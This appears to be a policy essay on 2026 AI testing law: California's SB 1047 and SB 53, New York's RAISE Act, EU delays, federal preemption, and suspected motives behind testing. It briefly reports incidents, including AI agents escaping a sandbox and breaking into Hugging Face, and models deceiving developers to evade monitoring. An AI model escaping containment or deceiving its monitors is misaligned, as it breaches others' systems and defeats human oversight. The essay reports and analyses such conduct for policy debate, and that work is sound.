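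*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports the strongest figure for AI's importance, from an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. In Jain's poll five months earlier, only 6% had named AI as one of their top two issues. Concern may have grown over the summer, but the questions also differ, because a voter can call many things a major factor but can name only two top issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of their electricity bills.

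According to Gage, the industry lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centres. Those results show real hostility to the building boom, but they don't show what voters think about testing AI models.

Campaign spending is no better a guide. Groups that wanted stricter rules on AI spent $44.4 million, and their industry opponents spent $27.9 million. Two of the groups that wanted stricter rules tried to defeat a total of 11 candidates, and all 11 lost, but some might have lost anyway in such a one-sided election.

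AI also gave neither party a clear advantage before the elections. In late September, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Hashim's view therefore seems more accurate. The elections mattered to testing mainly because they gave control of Congress to the party whose members had proposed most of the stricter bills.

### Is fear a good reason for a test?

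One objection to citing polls is that public concern is not evidence of danger. Most people have never examined a frontier model, and a majority can be wrong about what these models can do. Public fear is also partly a response to expert warnings. Quinnipiac's September poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, so an official who cites both may be counting the same evidence twice.

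The objection is correct about facts, but a testing policy also depends on a value judgement. Researchers can estimate how likely an accident is, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear in return for better software. In a democracy, voters have a fair claim to decide that. Quinnipiac came close to asking them in its question about safety standards, which mentioned slower development, and 86% were willing to accept it.

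This reply is a better argument for testing than for a ban. If the public's fears are exaggerated, a good test can help show that, whereas a ban would deprive people of a useful product because of a feeling. In the September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

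In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. That modestly supports testing for hacking and weapons, but a third is too large a share to justify ignoring loss of control.

Many voters also want protection for workers, which tests for hacking and biological weapons cannot provide. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

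## How did concern about overregulation shape the tests?

In 2026 polls, large majorities of Americans wanted mandatory testing, but no American law yet requires developers to pass a test before releasing a model. California came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have required safety assessments and banned some releases. Worries about overregulation stopped that bill from becoming law, and they explain much of what later laws leave out.

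### The bill that California's governor vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered expensive modified versions of those models. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer would have had to:

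1. write a safety plan before training began, including a testing procedure, and build the ability to shut the model down completely
2. assess before release whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests
3. hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable
4. hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

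The second and third duties would also have applied before a company used a model internally for anything other than training or reasonable evaluation. Developers would have decided for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, without needing an official to approve their models, but the attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

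Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* summed up most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes the first duty but not the third, the ban on unreasonable risk, which a developer could not have escaped by writing a lenient policy.

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins. OpenAI and other large companies opposed it, and eight of California's representatives in Congress intervened, which is unusual for a state bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

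Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and said a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He had three main objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the public could gain "a false sense of security".
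- It ignored how people would use a model, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and rules for such a young technology had to be adaptable.

The first objection is a reason to cover more models, which is hard to reconcile with Newsom's worry about curtailing innovation. It also can't have been decisive, because a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold. The second objection makes sense for a system that screens job applicants, but a model's ability to write exploits does not depend on what most customers do with it.

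The third objection was the strongest because, in September 2024, the published trials on biological weapons had found no statistically significant benefit from AI, and no agent was known to have escaped a test and broken into a company's systems. Supporters replied that the danger might arrive before the evidence. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release. The bill would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted by requiring developers to test their models and record the results.

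### Publishing a plan instead of passing a test

Newsom asked a group of experts for a new approach, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener turned their recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to make it more like California's law.

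| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply above | $100 million training cost | $500 million annual revenue | $100 million total computing cost | $500 million annual revenue |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
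| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. The state sets no standard that these frameworks have to meet.

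Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let companies keep assessments of models used only internally private and send confidential summaries to the state instead. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, although one AI company, Anthropic, supported the bill.

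Illinois brought back audits with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

There is a good case for this lighter approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A biology test written into law in 2024 might have been too easy for models a year later. The drawback is that a company with a weak plan can comply as long as it is honest about the plan.

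### What the first year of SB 53 showed

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not applied the extra safeguards that its own framework required to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

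OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI believed this model could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. A company that writes the rule it must follow can benefit from vague wording. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

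The Hugging Face break-in in July exposed a larger gap. State officials said it fell below the threshold for a report, according to Pho. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the duty to report covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured or the harm is catastrophic. The July 2025 version of the bill, described in an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also covered loss of control that damaged property or financial interests. That wording might well have applied to the break-in, but legislators removed it two months later.

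Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who chairs that committee, is less sure how the law applies. Her office says it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents had to be reported, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). One clause that might require a report covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring. It exempts only tests designed to provoke that behaviour, and OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exemption may not apply.

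OpenAI, which had supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, then asked California to strengthen the law. In August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Ziosi and her co-authors defend the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but say California still has to make sure it hears about serious incidents. Some of them have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic and the state office that receives the reports. That office must send the legislature an annual summary of incidents starting in January 2027, so the public does not yet know how many reports it has received.

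The first year gives little support to predictions that state rules would slow the industry. Developers kept releasing frontier models every few months. But this is weak evidence about stricter laws, because SB 53 lets a company publish its report on launch day.

In December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and officials could suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *RTFB* that the bill would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Newsom's administration has recommended baseline safety standards and a "kill switch", both similar to parts of SB 1047, though he still calls his veto of that bill the right decision at the time.

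### Europe delayed its product rules and kept its model tests

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause major parts of the AI Act for two years, including rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, and developers' duties under them began that August.

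The European Commission made concessions on its rules for high-risk uses of AI. In November 2025 it proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify EU technology law, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Lawmakers later postponed the rules to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. They also extended some of the relief for small businesses, such as simpler paperwork, to somewhat larger ones.

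European lawmakers therefore left the tests for frontier models largely unchanged. Those tests apply to a few rich developers, whereas the product rules affect thousands of companies, many of them European. The delay also means that people rejected by faulty hiring systems must wait longer for the Act's protection.

### Costs, small developers and open models

The best-known estimate of what AI rules cost comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies. In 2021 it put the cost of the proposed AI Act, a set of European product rules, at €31 billion over five years. A study for the European Commission had estimated the hours and wages needed for each duty, and the think tank applied figures from that study to forecasts of spending on AI.

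Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's study and so had their own work to defend, said the think tank had misused it. The highest cost, about 17% of the price of an AI system, applied only to high-risk systems and only to companies that didn't already meet any of the requirements. The study expected 5–15% of systems to be high-risk. If 10% were, the €31 billion would fall to about €3 billion, and further if companies already did some of the work. Neither figure is much use for estimating the cost of frontier testing, because lawmakers added those duties after 2021.

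The Active Site laboratory trial and the virology exam give a rough idea of testing costs. Together they cost about $2.3 million by METR's figures. That is 0.46% of annual revenue for the smallest company under SB 53's main duties, and 2.3% of the training cost of the cheapest model under SB 1047. These figures are for research projects and exclude legal fees, staff time and lost sales, but they suggest that the direct cost of testing is small for the companies these laws cover.

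SB 1047 threatened small developers less than much of the debate implied, since few start-ups spend $100 million on a single training run. The concern about open-weight models was more serious, because the bill forbade releasing a model if a modified copy would pose an unreasonable risk. A company might therefore have had no safe way to publish the weights of a very capable model. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who later co-led Newsom's expert group, warned that the bill would harm open-source developers and academic researchers, who rely on models that others publish.

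Wiener's side could answer that this was the right outcome for a truly dangerous model. The two sides disagree about how much evidence of danger should be enough. SB 1047 left developers to judge what was "unreasonable" and face a possible lawsuit afterwards. SB 53 avoids that problem because it bans nothing. Its revenue threshold protects start-ups, but it also exempts a well-funded company with a powerful model and low revenue from most of the law. That is close to the false security Newsom had warned about. Wiener now wants a lower threshold.

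Delay may cost developers more than the tests themselves, because a month without a new model means a month of lost sales. Users who would benefit, including people repairing software, also have to wait. In the clearest American example, the public waited 13 days longer for GPT-5.6 than OpenAI's approved partners did, after officials intervened with an open-ended request rather than under a testing law. A statute with a fixed deadline could be less disruptive than such a request, though a long compulsory review would be worse.

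### The argument from competition with China

Opponents of strict testing argue that delaying American models helps Chinese developers, who do not have to wait for American tests. If Chinese developers took the lead, they say, the most capable models would come from companies answerable to the Chinese state, and American defenders would face attackers with better tools. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expects persistent attacks using open models, many of them Chinese, and told the *Guardian* that people would need "really superior models to fend them off". OpenAI sells such models, but AISI's comparisons of open and closed models support his premise.

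The length of a review matters because the lead in hacking is only four to seven months. Thirty days is a seventh to a quarter of that lead, and the 90 days in Trump's cancelled draft would have been about two-fifths to three-quarters of it.

This arithmetic exaggerates the loss, however, because a review delays a release but not the research behind it. While officials test one model, the developer can train the next. American companies would lose some sales and user feedback, which help fund and improve later models, but they would keep making progress during each month-long review. The argument is much stronger against a rule that paused training.

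Chinese companies also face compulsory checks before they launch a public chatbot, yet they have stayed within months of the frontier. The comparison is limited, though, because those checks are content tests, which are cheap to run.

Some safety rules may even protect an American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased model weights, and anyone who stole those weights could catch up in a day.

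Trump's orders cite American dominance in AI but contain no estimate of how far a given rule would set the United States back. Nobody has yet measured how a testing rule affects the gap between the two countries.

### The fight over one national rule

Some companies and legislators want a single federal law instead of many state ones. Developers train a model once and sell it across the country, so one large state can in practice set the terms for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Federal testers also have secret information about weapons and hackers that state agencies lack. Fifty sets of rules could be especially hard on companies without a large legal department.

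Republicans in Congress first tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so on 11 December Trump issued Executive Order 14365 to put pressure on states. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override those state laws.

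The order did not stop the frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer. Colorado did weaken its AI law, but that law dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems. After Elon Musk's xAI sued and a judge put enforcement on hold in April 2026, the state replaced the law with a much lighter one, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

In June the Great American AI Act, the draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a narrower form of preemption (federal law overriding state law). For three years, it would have barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not from regulating the models' use. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Roll Call pointed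 out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing those laws and preempting them.

The draft's penalties, up to $1 million a day, were tougher than California's. But it would have stopped states from going further. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft.

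The complaint about fifty sets of state rules is weaker than it sounds for frontier models. Only three states have laws on these models, and New York and Illinois based theirs on California's. California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can meet most of both states' requirements by writing one detailed framework and reporting incidents within 72 hours. The complaint is stronger for AI used in hiring, lending and healthcare, where states' rules differ more. It could also become stronger for frontier models if California passes AB 1 and other states choose different tests.

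OpenAI has adapted to the deadlock in Congress with what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. Calvin, who now works for the advocacy group Encode, replied that this seemed to him like normal federalism.

Support for overriding the states had weakened by December, when all three main frontier proposals in Congress left stronger state laws in place. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) noted that nobody had formally introduced the full June draft, and that it could conflict with California's new bills if adopted as written.

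### Are bad rules hard to repeal?

Another reason for caution is that a mistaken rule may outlast the reasons for it. Agencies and auditors come to depend on it, and a politician who votes to repeal a safety law takes the blame for the next accident. The 10^26 threshold began as a stopgap in Biden's order, but California, New York and South Korea now use it.

Other AI rules have proved easy to remove or delay. Biden's reporting duty ended in a day, Colorado replaced its law, and the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses. None of the three was firmly established, so they are weaker evidence of how hard it would be to abolish a testing system after ten years. A legislature can reduce the risk of an outdated rule staying in force by giving it an expiry date or letting a regulator update it.

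The July 2025 version of SB 53 let California's attorney general update which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, and a state department now sends the legislature recommendations once a year. If the threshold for coverage turns out to be wrong, California will need a new law to change it.

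## Do the suspicions about hidden motives hold up?

Critics of AI testing often distrust the people behind it as well as the rules. Some think large developers want to burden their rivals, or that a small movement worried about human extinction has steered policy. Others suspect that security agencies want first access to powerful tools, or that politicians want control over companies. People rarely admit to such motives, so the most useful evidence is conduct that a hidden motive would explain and a sincere worry about safety would not.

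### Do large developers want to burden their rivals?

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the firms it governs, for example by keeping out competitors.

Testing rules could do this because much of the cost is the same for every company. The $2.3 million spent on the virology exam and the Active Site laboratory trial would be 0.46% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.023% for one with $10 billion. If Sacks was right, we would expect large developers to support strict rules even when they are close to becoming law, and we would expect the rules to cover those developers' cheaper competitors.

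OpenAI's recent position seems to fit these suspicions, though the company has not always wanted strict rules. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The article suggests that OpenAI had both genuine safety concerns and business interests, since compulsory reviews would favour well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market.

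| Date | OpenAI's position | Political situation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman suggests that a new agency license the most capable models | No federal bill is close to passing |
| August 2024 | The company opposes SB 1047 | California's legislature is about to pass it |
| May 2025 | Altman tells senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" | Trump has revoked Biden's reporting duty |
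| June 2026 | The company calls for compulsory federal testing | Trump's new order makes testing voluntary |
| August 2026 | The company asks California to require monitoring during training and evaluation | OpenAI's agents have recently broken into Hugging Face |

Some of these positions are compatible. A company can support mandatory tests without wanting officials to approve each release, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it preferred federal rules to state ones. Even so, it opposed SB 1047, the strictest American bill that came close to becoming law. The bill threatened open-weight models, which compete with OpenAI's products, so a company mainly interested in hurting rivals had a good reason to support it.

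Large developers have also lobbied to weaken rules. OpenAI urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, according to documents that *Time* obtained in 2023. In California, legislators removed compulsory audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Brockman gave the money personally, however, and less than a year later OpenAI was calling for compulsory testing.

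Federal lobbying disclosures are less helpful because companies must report how much they spend and which subjects they lobby on, but not whether they supported or opposed a bill. OpenAI, for example, reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before.

Large developers also disagreed about the June order. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to support it, according to TechRadar. RedState's *Musk and Sacks Fought It. Trump Signed the AI Order Anyway* (2026) described Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, as an opponent. Mark Zuckerberg had also reportedly spoken to Trump before the president cancelled the May version. If testing rules clearly helped established companies against newcomers, we would expect more of those established companies to have supported the order.

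### What Anthropic asked for

The leaked draft of Anthropic's federal bill is the best evidence of what the company wants. Hashim criticised it in detail. Outside evaluators would assess each developer's models and practices, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

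To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

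These proposals would serve the companies being regulated, so they fit the broad meaning of capture. They don't fit Sacks's version, because cheap audits and a weak regulator would also help Anthropic's rivals. A company trying to keep out newcomers would want expensive tests and strict licences for auditors.

Anthropic also had a reason to fear arbitrary orders. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models without publishing the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought the company worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. That fear explains why the draft requires a judge's approval, but not why the department could never set safety standards, even though standards would give companies more certainty about what officials expect.

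Hashim did find that the draft improved on the first FRONTIER Act, including in its provisions on company security, failures to contain a model, and AI systems that automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Anthropic had also supported SB 53 when other companies opposed it. The company's record is mixed, but the draft is a good reason not to assume that a company will support strong rules for itself just because it warns about AI.

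### Who has read the August framework?

The White House's framework for voluntary testing offers another way to check for capture. On 4 August 2026, officials previewed it for staff from leading technology companies. They had not published it and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview.

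In a letter first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthened the biggest developers. A company that has read the rules can prepare for a review and may persuade officials to change them.

Three people familiar with the framework said it would exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). It would focus on the best American models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies would therefore face reviews while their cheaper open competitors would not, the opposite of what Sacks's theory predicts.

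Secrecy could do more damage in the choice of "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a covered model early. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that this could give some companies preferential access to the most capable models. One security firm might get a new model a month before a competitor. Without published criteria, the excluded firm could not tell whether officials had judged its security inadequate or favoured its rival.

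Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It later narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework's text, the terms for companies joining the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangements. On 30 October officials replied that they had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

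The withheld records include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged communications within government. If companies saw the same text in the August preview, the last exemption is hard to reconcile with that preview, because it normally covers advice and drafts that stay inside the government.

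National security can justify keeping the hacking benchmark secret, and publishing a list of trusted partners might show attackers where to find a powerful model. But it is much harder to see how an explanation of the government's legal authority would help a hacker. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that by mid-October outsiders still did not know exactly which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

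The secrecy clearly helps the companies at the preview, but that does not show officials intended it to. They may simply have invited the companies whose models they planned to test.

### Did a movement worried about extinction steer policy?

The source who told Axios that Trump's cancelled order was "just something doomers wanted" voiced one version of this suspicion. The suspects are usually members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats extinction as one of its main concerns. If they had steered policy, we would expect to find their money and staff close to the decisions. We would also expect testing to depend on their influence, and officials outside the movement to have little interest in testing.

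The funding and staff links behind these suspicions are easy to find. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirement for powerful models. That year RAND had received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had long supported efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe.

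Jason Matheny worked in Biden's White House before becoming RAND's president. Open Philanthropy also funded fellowships through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI specialists in federal departments and congressional offices. In April 2024 the government made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the new American institute. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, one of GPT-4's early testers, and had publicly warned of a substantial risk of AI takeover.

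These links make it likely that the movement influenced the reporting duty. A plausible example is the inclusion of self-replication in the interim list of tests, despite little evidence of danger. But the links do not show that officials would otherwise have ignored the subject. A government writing rules for frontier models needs specialists, and in 2023 many of those who had studied catastrophic risks had worked with or received money from this small group of organisations. Much of Biden's order also dealt with subjects outside the movement's priorities, such as discrimination, jobs and privacy.

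The same funder has supported several organisations that produce evidence about AI risk, including Epoch AI, SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute. This is a weakness because groups that depend on one funder may choose similar questions and share assumptions. It matters less for studies whose methods and results outsiders can examine.

Several results from these organisations were also inconvenient for anyone trying to raise alarm. RAND found no significant benefit from AI in planning a biological attack. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding software flaws was unclear. If funding had determined the findings, such results should be rarer, though funders could still influence which studies researchers start.

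The events of 2026 are a better test. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement, and Sacks, a strong critic of "doomers", had been his AI adviser. Yet Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross came to support early testing because they worried about banks and computer networks. Their order did not mention extinction, so people outside the movement had found their own reason to test models.

However, the officials first learned of the danger from Anthropic, which has its own ties to the movement, so their route was not completely separate. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent donor to work on extinction risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. A critic could say that the same network had simply found a more persuasive danger.

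That criticism was strongest in April, when nearly all the public evidence came from Anthropic. It weakened once Britain's AI Security Institute had run its own tests of Mythos and OpenAI's models had shown similar abilities. The movement probably helped to put testing on the government's agenda in 2023, but the return to testing three years later depended on evidence that convinced people who did not share the movement's views.

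### Do security agencies want the first look?

Görgen suspected that intelligence agencies wanted to be the first to use a powerful tool. Merve Hickok raised a related concern in Tech Policy Press, asking who gets to evaluate the most powerful systems, on what terms, and who learns the results. If early access were the real purpose of testing, we would expect the agencies to receive models before ordinary defenders, try to keep the models from foreign governments, and be reluctant to reveal the flaws that the models help them find.

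The June order meets the first condition, since officials can have a covered model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. Ropes & Gray noted that the order gave the leading role to an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, by letting the NSA's director decide which models are covered. The NSA protects government networks and spies on foreign ones, and a model that is good at breaking into computers would help with both.

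Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute criticized the order on grounds that make the suspicion about first access more serious, though he did not accuse the agencies of wanting it. After officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, he said the government's vetting was "not voluntary at all", according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). If he is right, a developer cannot easily refuse to hand over a model even if it suspects that the NSA wants to use it for spying.

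The September request that American agencies test new models before AISI did is further evidence. Koopman (2026) reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* that Anthropic appeared to comply. The company did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model and said that access was initially limited to American organisations.

As a second reason for the request, besides the developers' nationality, a senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies. That fits the June order's aim of giving defenders a head start. But it is a weak reason to exclude a small team of British testers, unless officials feared that the model or its findings would leak.

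The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both can be true if the Americans tested it first and then allowed the British to test it. In that case, the policy sometimes determined the order of testing without excluding anyone.

The administration soon reversed the request. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A government determined to keep these tools for its own agencies would probably have maintained the request for more than a few weeks. But the reversal came after public criticism, so it is better evidence of how much officials valued exclusive access than of why they first asked for it.

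Other parts of the June order also fit defence better than spying. CSIS pointed out that the Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software flaws, while the departments with most of the government's cyber expertise have consulting roles. Its analysts thought this might put the wrong offices in charge. The arrangement would be odd if intelligence agencies had designed the order mainly for their own benefit.

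The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) argued for early access on defensive grounds, describing the cancelled May order as a way for federal agencies and the defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models before release. A hospital or power company can use a model to find its own weaknesses, but an agency with the same model could also look for weaknesses in foreign systems.

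The best way to distinguish these uses would be to see what happens to the flaws that officials discover. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about an unknown flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work, and the White House published the rules in 2017. If officials reported how many flaws they had found with early access and how many they had disclosed, outsiders could judge whether defenders were benefiting. Officials have published no such figures for the new framework.

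Security agencies almost certainly want early access to the models, since seeking it is part of their job. But the evidence does not show that their interest was the main reason for the tests. Agencies could have used the models under confidential contracts without delaying anyone else's access.

### Does testing give politicians control over companies?

Thierer himself suspected a political motive. After the withdrawal of Fable 5, he said the administration's priority had apparently become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". He feared that companies out of favour would have to pull their models from the world market to satisfy people in government. Protect Democracy made a similar charge when it sued for the August framework. The group said in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the administration had retaliated against AI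 companies before and had used regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment.

If the aim were political control, we would expect officials to favor loyal companies over others with equally capable models, and to prefer private pressure to published rules. We would also expect the people who run the tests to answer to political appointees, who could then influence the results.

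The government's treatment of Anthropic gives these suspicions some support. A few months after the company quarreled with the military over the use of its models, the Commerce Department used an untested legal power to ban Fable 5 over what Anthropic described as a minor jailbreak. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

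OpenAI's treatment is the best evidence against these suspicions. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee supporting Trump, according to campaign finance filings, but officials still got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Officials also lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after a new evaluation, without any public sign that the company had given in on military use.

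The suspicion is more persuasive as a criticism of the system than as an explanation of why officials created it. Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the timing of its reviews to win concessions from developers. No published account shows officials demanding a political favour in return for a release, but private calls and unpublished rules would make such a demand hard to detect.

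When the administration presented the September accord, Vice-President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Cooperation can be quicker and less burdensome than regulation, but it also gives officials more freedom to favor one company over another, because a company can challenge an unfair rule in court more easily than unfair treatment in a phone call.

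### How independent is CAISSI?

Political influence over CAISSI, the US testing body, would matter even more, because it could affect the evidence as well as the decision. Two former government officials said in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by November 2026 CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that a month earlier the administration had been planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

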